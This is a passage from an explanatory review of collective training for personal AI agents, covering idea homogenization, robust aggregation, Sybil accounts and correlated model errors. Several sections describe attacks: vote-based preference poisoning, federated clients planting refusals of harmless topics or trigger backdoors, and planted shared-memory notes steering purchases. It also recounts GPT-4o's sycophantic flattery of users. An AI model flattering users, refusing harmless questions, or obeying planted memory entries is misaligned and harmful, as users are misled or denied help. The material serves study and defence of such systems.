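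Agents that only comment on people's writing seem to have a small effect on how similar people's ideas are. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write two short essays, some with feedback from one or two AI assistants. The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 without help, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two that had different roles. The difference between one assistant and none was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two was not. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

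Studies of student writing have produced mixed results on whether AI makes essays more alike. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found no sign that access to AI did so. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six structural features. AI made some features more uniform and others, such as the number of perspectives, more varied. Depth of argument became less varied with one prompt but more varied when the same model was given a more specific prompt.

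People's decisions can converge even when an AI tends to support what each person already favors. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on questions such as how to invest or how much to give away, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions still shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers had expected it to grow. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot also made people more accurate, so some of this convergence was useful. A more flattering version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), opinions seemed to converge faster in a mixed group of people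 and language models than among people alone, but the researchers ran each of these two conditions only once.

These experiments mostly measure what people write or choose with AI help, which can change while their tastes stay the same. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Yiyong Zhou and others reported in 2026 that people's work remained more alike after they stopped using AI. That result comes closest to showing a lasting change, but it concerns creative work and doesn't show that users of personal agents come to want the same things.

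### Could sharing increase variety?

Without sharing, Tom might use a company's default model, which is the same for everyone. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, agents that shared a reward model and then adapted it predicted their users' choices far better than agents that learned alone. The simulated users had opposite tastes, so the adapted models must have become quite different. Sharing a model and then personalising it can therefore serve unusual users better than a single default.

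But those tests measured predictions, and an agent might predict Tom's choices well and still write much like Ana's agent. A direct test would give the same request to many people's personalised agents and check whether their answers vary more than a default model's and whether the differences match those between the users. No published experiment appears to have done this by early December 2026.

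Researchers have mostly studied other questions about personalisation. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask ordinary or personalised models for advice daily for five days. They found that personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) leaves to future work how to vary a personalised model's answers, even for a single user.

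The closest substitute is a mathematical model by Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. Each person in it has a preferred writing style but moves partway towards the style of an AI model, which in turn learns from what people write. Let λ be the strength of the pull towards the AI, and let ρ be the share of the AI's new learning that comes from its own user instead of everyone. If λ is the same for all users, the difference between any two people's styles eventually settles at this fraction of the difference between their preferred styles:

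(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ = 0.5, people keep half their differences if the AI learns only from the whole population (ρ = 0), two-thirds if half of its learning comes from its own user, and all of them if it learns only from its own user (ρ = 1). In simulations with 100 writers, a measure of variety rose from 0.057 to 0.171 as ρ went from 0 to 1. The simulations did not involve real users, and the benefit of personalisation follows from the assumption that each AI learns its own user's style.

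The model also gives a possible reason why people may not protect variety by themselves. Someone who adopts the common style gains clarity and polish, but makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive by comparison. Because that loss falls on others, people can conform more than would be best for the group.

### What could keep the agents different

Private adapters are the most direct remedy, but they have to overcome whatever the collective model has learned. If the collective model favours short answers by 58 to 1, Tom's adapter must shift the odds 58-fold to write long answers half the time, compared with 1.5-fold if the preference is 1.5 to 1. Adapters should therefore work better when the common training preserves some variety.

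Slocum and colleagues propose a method called soft preference learning. It separates the reward for varied output from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so developers can adjust each on its own. At one setting, a 60/40 split in taste gives a 60/40 split in output, if the starting model is neutral. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, the method produced more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual approach of increasing randomness. It worked best at settings that still favoured the majority somewhat. Some disagreement in preference data is error, and a model that copies the proportions exactly also copies the errors.

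Agents can also include less common answers among the choices they offer. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and training on such sets taught models minority preferences better than training on answers pooled from 21 models. Producing these sets requires only a different prompt, but if a personal agent did this, Ana would sometimes have to read a long draft she didn't want. That seems acceptable for a question about eggs, but an agent shouldn't book an unwanted flight to see how its user reacts.

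Using several models helps somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues' agent drew on five models and a range of invented personalities, most ways of working preserved more variety than they did with a single model. But this variety may not match anyone's taste, and Tom gains little from an agent that differs at random. Davey and colleagues' results also suggest that models from five companies would vary less than five people would.

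Separate collective models for different groups of users would make agents vary according to people's actual preferences. Each group would still need personalisation, because its model could apply the majority's preference to every member. If 60% of night-shift workers prefer short answers, a model trained only on that group could give short answers to all of them.

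## Can a few participants steer everyone's agent?

Averaging can make everyone's agent share the majority's taste, but a few participants may also pull the collective model towards something most users don't want. Malicious participants can submit false data, perhaps to make every agent recommend a fraudulent ticket site. Users who mean no harm may exaggerate their preferences because their real ones would barely move the average. A firm can also pose as thousands of users whose contributions all look ordinary. The operator has easier ways to steer the model, such as the hidden bonus described earlier.

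These cases need different defences. A limit on each user's influence restrains someone who exaggerates their preferences, but a firm with ten thousand accounts can still have ten thousand times as much influence as the limit allows one user.

### A hundred votes among ten thousand

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines what one ordinary chatbot user can do when a company trains its model centrally on user feedback. The attacker can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but can't write the model's answers or edit the training data. So the attacker must get the model to make a false statement some of the time, and vote for it when it appears. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback, trained the model on both, and then asked it ordinary questions about the subject.

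In one test, the false statement described an invented animal. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so an operator who ran only that test would have missed the change.

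Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback to see how often a model would choose a false financial news story. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% with none. A user who rates ten answers a day could cast 100 votes in ten days. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counter the poisoned examples because it has little bearing on the false story.

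Theory seems to suggest the opposite. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, proved for simplified models that the amount of false data an attacker needs depends on how much data the developer already has. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe this relationship as linear growth. But the attacker in this theory wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, while Hillel and colleagues changed a model's output on one subject.

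Rarely discussed subjects are much easier to poison with false votes than common tastes. Suppose a network has 10,000 comparisons between short and long answers, evenly split. A hundred false votes for short answers raise their share from 50% to about 50.5%. But if nobody else has expressed a view on a small ticket agency, a hundred false votes about it are the only evidence the network has.

The experiment's main results come from only one model, with 7 billion weights, and commercial systems may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test. When they asked open questions instead of multiple-choice ones, the model still gave its original answers about the animal and the news, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. An insecure programming habit spread more easily, appearing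 in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples, perhaps because the model had already learned it.

The training method also made a large difference. The figures above come from a method that learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, Hillel and colleagues report only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. Both are far below 65%, although the researchers call the results comparable.

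### Malicious clients in federated training

A participant in federated learning has more power than a voter, because training happens on the participant's own device. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested this with instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers rather than on preferences. Ten clients with 500 examples each trained adapters for Llama2-7B over 30 rounds. The malicious clients used examples in which the model refuses harmless questions about a chosen subject: men, the Democratic Party, gamers or lawyers.

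Al Mamun and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%. At 10%, the finished model refused an average of 59% of questions on the chosen subjects. The figure rose to 66% when the malicious clients also changed their training formula to give refusals extra weight. The model refused fewer than 10% of questions on other subjects, and its helpfulness and safety scores stayed close to normal.

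They then tested four defences against two malicious clients out of ten that were trying to make the model refuse questions about the Democratic Party. The model refused 95% to 98% of these questions without a defence and 91% to 97% with the defences. It had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, so only a small change was needed to make it refuse questions about a new subject. The malicious updates were closer to the previous round's model than the honest ones were, so a filter that looked for large changes would have picked out the honest clients.

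Controlling one client in ten would take 100,000 accounts in a network of a million. An attack on a narrower target may need fewer. In centralized training, Al Mamun and colleagues got a model to refuse 73% of questions about the Democratic Party's healthcare policy by poisoning 0.2% of the data.

Preference training can also go wrong by accident. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using federated DPO with ten clients. They made 40% of the data harmful to imitate users who haven't thought about the toxic material in their chat logs. An automated program then got around the finished model's safety training in 77% of attempts.

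The server can't remove such examples because it never sees them. Zhu and colleagues therefore put a small safety classifier on each device. When it flags a request, the device trains the model to prefer a refusal over the harmful answer. This helps honest users with bad data, but a malicious client can switch the classifier off. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that untrusted data held by honest clients may be a more practical threat than a few malicious ones. For a personal agent, such data could include a web page somebody wrote hoping many agents would learn from it.

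### One false note in a shared memory

A shared memory doesn't average contributions, so nothing dilutes a false one. If an attacker adds the note "for trains to Bristol, buy from this site" and Tom's agent retrieves it, that note alone can determine where Tom's money goes. *SMSR* (2026) points out that agents treat retrieved memories as examples to follow, so stored data works like an instruction. When many users share a memory, one person's session can affect everyone who comes later. *SMSR* cites an earlier attack, MINJA, that got its entries into shared memories about 98% of the time.

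*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems, and false entries affected later tasks in all of them, though much more in some than in others. A good part of the difference seems to come from what each system does to an entry between storing and retrieving it.

The attacker can be outside the network. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes documents containing planted text that looks like a statement of the user's preferences, so the agent stores it. An attacker can also trick an agent into taking a harmful step during a task. If the agent turns that session into a reusable skill, it can't separate the harmful step from the legitimate ones, and later rounds of self-improvement reinforce it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), checking each agent separately isn't enough to stop this, because the bad entry spreads from one user to another through the memory itself.

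If the operator keeps a record of who contributed each note, it can at least delete everything that came from one account. It could also hold back a note until several unrelated users' agents have learned the same lesson. This would stop a single liar, but it would also delay a useful warning that only one person has had reason to give.

### Honest people who exaggerate

Suppose five people share one setting for how detailed answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the setting is the average of what they report. Four of them want 3, 4, 4 and 5, and Priya wants 6. If everyone is honest, the setting is 4.4. If Priya reports 10 instead, it rises to 5.2, which is closer to what she wants.

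She gains nothing by exaggerating if the network uses the median, which is the middle report. The median of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 is 4, and it is still 4 if she reports 10. Her report affects the median only by which side of the middle it falls on.

The other four can exaggerate too. If all five keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by changing theirs, the three who want 3, 4 and 4 end up reporting 0, and the two who want 5 and 6 report 10. The average is 4, the same as the median of honest reports. But the records show three people who want no detail and two who want as much as possible. An agent that used those records to personalise its answers would serve all five badly.

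People can exaggerate a preference by hiding their exceptions, even when they only choose between two answers and never state a number. If Ana picks the short answer 90% of the time, the weight that best fits her choices is 2.20. If she forces herself to pick it 99% of the time, the weight rises to 4.60. But her own agent learns from the same choices, so it will rarely offer her the long answers she sometimes likes. Good personalisation also gives her less reason to try to shift the average. The temptation to exaggerate is greatest where one result applies to everyone, such as how all agents treat strangers.

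In general, no voting rule can remove the temptation to misreport preferences without a serious drawback. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner, without using chance, from three or more options that can each win, when people may rank the options in any order. Every such rule either is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins, or sometimes lets somebody gain by misreporting.

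The theorem doesn't cover every case. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The median works for the detail setting because the options lie on a line and each person prefers those nearer to their favourite, which rules out many possible rankings. If chance is allowed, the network can pick a user at random and follow that person's choice, so nobody gains by lying. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that profitable lies are common or easy to find. For many voting rules, a liar needs to know how others will vote. Averaging is unusually easy to exploit, since Priya only had to know that the others wanted less detail than she did.

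Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the theorem to preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that one strategic person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In its example, someone who disagrees with everybody else shifts the whole model toward their own preferences by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

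Preventing this completely can make the model much less valuable to participants on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that when k people train a model, a strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value, or 1% with 100 people. The worst case occurs when, for example, the method always follows one person whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's.

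The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model to each person's choices and takes the median of each weight across people. Because these estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result over the plausible values. The possible gain from lying shrinks as people supply more comparisons.

This guarantee requires that the model can vary each feature of its answers independently, but features are often linked. For example, a one-line answer has little room for reasons. The limit on lost value also includes a term that grows in proportion to the number of people and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each person supplies. If the number of users doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same. The method might still work well in a network of a million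 people, but the guarantee would be weak.

### Rules that resist extreme contributions

The median is one of several replacements for the average. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Clipping limits how far each report can be from a reference point, such as the previous round's result, before averaging. The table applies these rules to the five people above. The trimmed mean drops one report from each end, and clipping allows a distance of 2 from a reference point of 4.

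| Reports | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest: 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4.4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Priya reports 10 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Priya reports 1,000 | 203.2 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| All honest, plus six fake accounts reporting 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

For a model with millions of weights, the server can take the median or trimmed mean of each weight separately. Another rule, Krum, keeps one client's complete update, the one closest to its nearest neighbours, and discards the rest.

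Federated averaging has another weakness, because each agent reports its own number of preference pairs. If Tom's agent had claimed 30,000 pairs instead of 30 in the earlier three-agent round, the shared weight would have been −0.199 instead of 0.18, almost exactly the −0.2 his agent sent. Capping the number of pairs that count would prevent this.

Taking a median doesn't stop a few participants from steering the result if people's influence depends on how much data they have. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on medical data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In a group that trained a model to recognise skin conditions, one centre held 53.4% of the images. When the median was weighted by the amount of data, this centre decided the result alone, without any attack. Counting every participant equally avoids that, but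 gives each fake account as much influence as a real participant.

These rules can also perform poorly against attacks they were designed for. In *FedReason* (2026), three of ten clients reversed the direction of their updates. Accuracy fell to chance with plain averaging and to between 51% and 57% with the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, compared with about 88% without an attack. Two other methods reached 85% to 86% by judging clients against a small set of the server's own examples. Such examples are fairly easy to collect when questions have correct answers, but when clients send preferences, whoever chooses the examples also decides whose taste counts as normal.

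A developer can also limit the influence of individual comparisons. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate in advance how far reversing each preference pair would shift the training. They then remove the pairs with the largest possible effect, or give them less weight. This doesn't require knowing who the attackers are. But these pairs are the ones whose two answers differ most, so the method distorts the result somewhat even when nobody has reversed any pairs.

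### One person with many accounts

In the table's last row, six fake accounts outnumber five real people and so control the median. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. John Douceur showed in 2002 that a large network can't reliably prevent it under realistic conditions without a central authority to vouch for identities. This is a particular problem for agents that exchange models directly, with no server.

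An attacker with fewer than half of a network's accounts can still have a majority in some rounds. Suppose 30% of the accounts are fake and each round uses a random sample of 25. The fakes will be a majority in about 2% of rounds, or roughly seven out of 400.

Differential privacy offers little protection, because it limits the influence of each account rather than each person. The noise that hid five honest users in the earlier example wouldn't hide a thousand fake accounts that all reported the same preference, because their combined signal would be 100 times as large as the noise.

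The operator can make accounts harder to create by asking for a phone number, a payment or an identity document. Each check excludes some real people, and an identity document links a named person to a network that may be sensitive, such as the one for people with depression. Cryptographic credentials can reduce this risk by letting people prove they hold a valid registration without revealing which one, but they can't stop a firm from paying real people for the use of their accounts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that institutions with verified credentials could run a network without a central server. This is more practical for hospitals than for individuals.

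Delays help as well. The operator can ignore new accounts for their first few weeks, which gives it time to notice if, say, ten thousand of them appeared on the same day. It can also hold back a new version of the model for testing and release it to a small group first. Testing only catches an attack if it covers the behavior that the attack changed, and the invented animal and the selective refusals both left general test scores almost unchanged. Delays also slow honest corrections, including warnings about a fraudulent site.

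The MIT agents of 1994 were protected differently, because a fake peer would have had to earn the trust of each user's agent separately. A modern agent could similarly test each new collective model on its user's past choices and reject any version that predicts them worse. This would catch a model that got Tom's known tastes wrong, but not a false claim about something he has never asked about.

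### Privacy hides what a defender needs to see

The server can't calculate a median from the sum that secure aggregation gives it. In the earlier example, it received 161, −94 and −49. Their median, −49, is unrelated to the median of the agents' true contributions, which is 0. Krum and filters that compare clients with one another fail for the same reason.

Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, lets a group of servers check that each contribution is within an allowed range without seeing the contribution itself. This can limit each user's influence, but it doesn't show whether one firm sent a thousand contributions that were all within the range.

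The server can also divide agents into groups, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the group results. Suppose 1,000 agents form 40 groups of 25, the minimum in Kale's example. One attacker can spoil a whole group, so the median is safe only if attackers are in fewer than half the groups. As Malkani notes, there have to be more than twice as many groups as attackers, which here means at most 19 attackers. A median over individual updates could withstand 499. Smaller groups would tolerate more attackers but hide each person less well.

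Protected hardware could ease the conflict by inspecting individual updates where the operator can't see them and releasing only the result. Users would depend on that hardware, which has the weaknesses described earlier. For preference training, all of this is still a proposal. According to Jiang and colleagues, nobody has yet combined preference training with secure aggregation.

### When an honest minority looks like an attack

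Suppose ten users report how much their agents should favour step-free routes. Eight report 0, and the other two, who use wheelchairs, report 5. The average is 1, but the median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops two reports from each end, so neither of these reflects the wheelchair users' preference. Two attackers could have sent the same reports as the wheelchair users, so no rule that uses only the numbers could remove the attackers and keep the wheelchair users.

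Jiang and colleagues compare a community that distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. The two may send the same updates, and the researchers conclude that no existing method can tell them apart. They suggest using a small group of trusted clients to define a safe range, or testing whether an update changes the model's behaviour on questions with a known safe answer. Both make attacks harder, but if the trusted clients are all like Ana, the filter will flag Tom's updates as suspicious.

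Malkani measured who loses influence when nobody is attacking. The median, the trimmed mean and similar rules gave less weight to whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. In the heart-disease data, this was a Swiss hospital with 6% of the patients. In the other two datasets, larger participants tended to lose influence, so the cause was being different rather than being small. These results are for medical predictions, but taking the median of people's tastes involves the same arithmetic.

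Attackers are also harder to detect when honest users disagree. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the damage attackers can do depends on their share of the clients and on how much honest updates differ. Its design gives each client a private part of the model alongside the shared part, which helps control those differences. Private adapters might do the same for personal agents if they absorb enough of the disagreement between users.

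*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for clients whose updates are too similar, rather than for outliers. Attackers who share a goal tend to send similar updates, while honest clients' updates vary. The server measures the similarity of every pair of updates and excludes clients whose pattern of similarity to the others differs from the majority's. In tests with ten clients, up to four malicious clients trained the model to respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. With Llama-2, the trigger still worked 49% to 94% of the time under two older defences, depending on the attack, but never under the new method. Across all tests, the method wrongly flagged about 2% of honest clients.

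The honest clients in that experiment had varied data and no strong shared interest. Two hundred wheelchair users who all prefer step-free routes might also send very similar updates. A firm that knew about the filter could make its fake accounts less alike.

A group of fake accounts differs from a group of real people with unusual preferences in how many people are behind the accounts, which the updates don't record. To tell them apart, the operator needs outside evidence, such as identity checks or a conversation with some of the users. The operator could also give an unusual group its own model instead of discarding its updates. If each agent chooses the model that best predicts its own user, few real people's agents will choose a model trained by fake accounts. But the models must stay separate. In a common model that weights groups equally, as FedGD does, a group of five fake accounts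 could have as much influence as a group of fifteen real people.

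## Can the whole network become confidently wrong?

A network can go wrong without any attackers. If thousands of honest users share a mistake, their agents will pass it on, and the agreement among the agents will make the mistake look well supported.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the collective model makes 1,000 predictions about which of two answers a user will choose, each with 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 900 will be right. If only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model that made the same predictions with 70% confidence would make just as many mistakes, but its agents could better judge when to ask their users.

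A model can be well calibrated on average and still fail badly for a minority. Suppose it makes 1,000 predictions at 70% confidence, 750 about a majority and 250 about a minority. If it is right 675 times about the majority and 25 times about the minority, it is right 700 times in total. Its confidence then matches its overall accuracy, even though it is wrong about the minority 90% of the time.

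Errors about facts are easier to find than errors about what people want. Anyone can check a timetable to see whether the 8.10 train stops at Bristol, but there is no similar record of what a user wants. The closest standard is what the user would endorse after some thought, and their choices are only evidence of that. If a model predicts that 80% of users will pick a flattering review of their business plan over a frank one, and 80% do, the model is calibrated about choices. But if only 40% of all users would still endorse choosing the flattering review the next day, a network that treats choices as wishes overestimates the demand for flattery by 40 percentage points.

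### How a thousand agents can be worth three

Averaging many estimates removes errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Say 1,000 agents each estimate how late a train will be, with a typical error of 10 minutes. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about 20 seconds. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, then n agents are worth only this many independent ones:

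1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.3, 1,000 agents are equivalent to 1/(0.3 + 0.0007), or about 3.3, independent agents. Their average will typically be off by 5.5 minutes. A million agents would also be equivalent to about 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/r. A network that treated its agents as independent would report an error of seconds when the real error was several minutes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied an equivalent formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of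 the sentences were ambiguous, but the nine were worth only 2.0 independent judges on a test of choosing the better of two responses, where the right answers were fixed in advance. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the sentences would be worth four to six independent judges.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, the share of false claims that both accept is

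p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models by reading their verdicts from their internal activity. With one reading method, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but their rate of shared errors was only a little lower, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate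 models agreed more often when both were wrong.

None of these tests involved personal agents. Agents in a federated network might make more similar errors because they share a collective model, or less similar ones because they learn from different people.

### A bias that users had in common

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

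This happened even though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Ratings from that many people can cancel out individual moods and accidents, but not a liking for agreement that most people share.

More data can make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose a frank answer is worth 1 point more to people than a flattering one, but the pleasure of being flattered raises the flattering answer's rating by an average of 1.5 points. The flattering answer will then be rated 0.5 points higher on average. If individual ratings of the difference vary by about 3 points, the average from nine users has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the result is unclear. With a million users, the margin is about 0.006 points, and the network has what looks like overwhelming evidence that the worse answer is better.

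OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so it was open to the same bias. A small group of expert testers, who judged the model in a different way, included some who said it felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them and later called that decision "the wrong call".

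The rollout began on 24 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th and began restoring the old version on the 28th. This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also reported that a memory of the user made sycophancy worse in some cases, which may be a concern for personal agents, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

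### How an AI learns from people who learn from it

In the sycophancy case, the users were biased from the start. A network can also create a distortion by training on opinions it has already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically.

Everyone in the model wants to estimate the same number. Each person makes one observation at the start, which may be off in either direction, and receives no further evidence. The best available answer is the average of all these observations. Then the following happens:

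1. People talk, and each replaces their belief with a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs.
2. The AI takes a weighted average of everyone's original beliefs as its first output. Its training weights determine how much each group counts.
3. From then on, people combine what their contacts believe with what the AI tells them.
4. The AI keeps updating its output using people's current beliefs, which it has already influenced.

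The last two steps repeat according to these rules:

new belief = (1 − β) × average of contacts' beliefs + β × AI's output

new AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

Here β is people's reliance on the AI. A high ρ means slow updating, because the AI keeps most of its old output.

For example, a majority might be twice the size of the minority, with people five times as likely to be connected to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other. This ratio is called homophily. In this case, majority members give 10/11 of their attention to their own group and 1/11 to the minority, while minority members give 5/7 to their own group and 2/7 to the majority.

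The majority, 67% of the population, starts with a belief of 1 and the minority with 0, so the right answer is 0.667. Without an AI, everyone ends up at 0.759, which means the majority's observations determine 76% of the result.

Now add an AI with β = 0.5 for everyone. When both groups rely on the AI equally, the paper's first theorem simplifies to

final belief = (m + k × c) / (1 + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/β

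The AI's first output is m. The number c is a weighted average of what the AI would get if it applied the same training weights to people's beliefs after each round of conversation with one another. The first round counts for half, the second for a quarter, and so on. With fast updating (ρ = 0.1), k is 1.8, so c matters more. With slow updating (ρ = 0.9), k is 0.2, so the result stays close to m.

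| Training weight on the majority | First output (m) | After conversation (c) | Final belief, fast updating | Final belief, slow updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, its share of the population | 0.667 | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.675 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.887 |

When the weights match the population, the AI brings people closer to the right answer than conversation alone. Slow updating works better in this case because the AI's first output was right and conversation only distorts it. When 90% of the weight is on the majority, the AI leaves people further from the right answer than having no AI, and slow updating makes the error last longer. The AI should then update from people's views sooner, because its first output is worse than what they would learn by talking.

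### Why fast updating is fragile

An operator will rarely know exactly how segregated its users are or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore examined whether one set of training weights can improve on having no AI in every case within a range of these conditions. Their main theorem shows that a range of weights can do so when ρ is above a threshold, but that practically no weights can when ρ is below it, where updating is fast.

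The worked example shows how weights that suit one population can fail in another. If the weights still equal the population shares, but the majority's reliance on the AI is 0.1 and the minority's is 0.9, fast updating brings everyone to 0.784, which is worse than the 0.759 without AI. Minority members take most of their beliefs from an AI that mainly reflects the majority, and they have little influence themselves. Slow updating gives 0.712, still better than without AI.

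This test is demanding because the weights have to work for every level of reliance in each group, from almost none to almost total, and across a wide range of segregation. For a majority twice the minority's size, the proof assumes that homophily ranges from a value above 4 to a value above 40, though Acemoglu and colleagues say these bounds may not be necessary.

If the operator knows its population, some weights help at any updating speed, so the theorem doesn't show that fast updating always makes people less well informed. In the example with equal reliance, the AI helps with 47% to 76% of the weight on the majority when updating is fast, compared with a narrower range of 56% to 76% when it is slow.

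In a population like this one, if both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority has more than 80% of the weight, the AI always makes the result worse, and more segregation increases the error. When reliance on the AI is low enough, giving the minority more than half the weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but hurts when the groups are either well mixed or very separate.

### One global AI or several local ones

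Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local AIs that each specialise in one topic. There are two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. Each local AI trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, the local AIs improve the result on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global AI worsens the result on at least one topic.

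The table continues the earlier example with fast updating. The right answer is now 1 for both topics, and each figure is the distance from that answer. The global AI uses population weights and a reliance of 0.5. For the local AIs, reliance is 0.5 in the group that knows the topic and 0.2 in the other group.

| | Error on the majority's topic | Error on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 |
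| Global AI | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Local AIs | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The global AI uses the same weights for both topics, so giving one group more weight lowers the error on that group's topic and raises the error on the other by the same amount. Its two errors always add up to 1. The local AIs' errors always add up to less than 1, so the global AI must do worse than they do on at least one topic.

This result depends heavily on how the model treats ignorance. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0, and the global AI averages that in as if it were an observation. A real agent could leave the question blank, and a real collective model could learn that night-shift workers know more about night buses. The theorem is a good reason to record who has first-hand knowledge, but it doesn't prove that a network should split its model by group. In the earlier experiments on preferences,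 one common model was often the better starting point. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a related theoretical paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, finds that pooling people's general knowledge more effectively always raises welfare and makes a collapse of that knowledge less likely.

### Applying the theory to preferences

The model measures success against the average of everyone's original observations, whose errors are independent. If all users overrate flattery, that average contains the bias, and an AI that matched it exactly would count as perfect. The theory therefore addresses distortions that arise as beliefs circulate, but not the kind of bias that affected GPT-4o.

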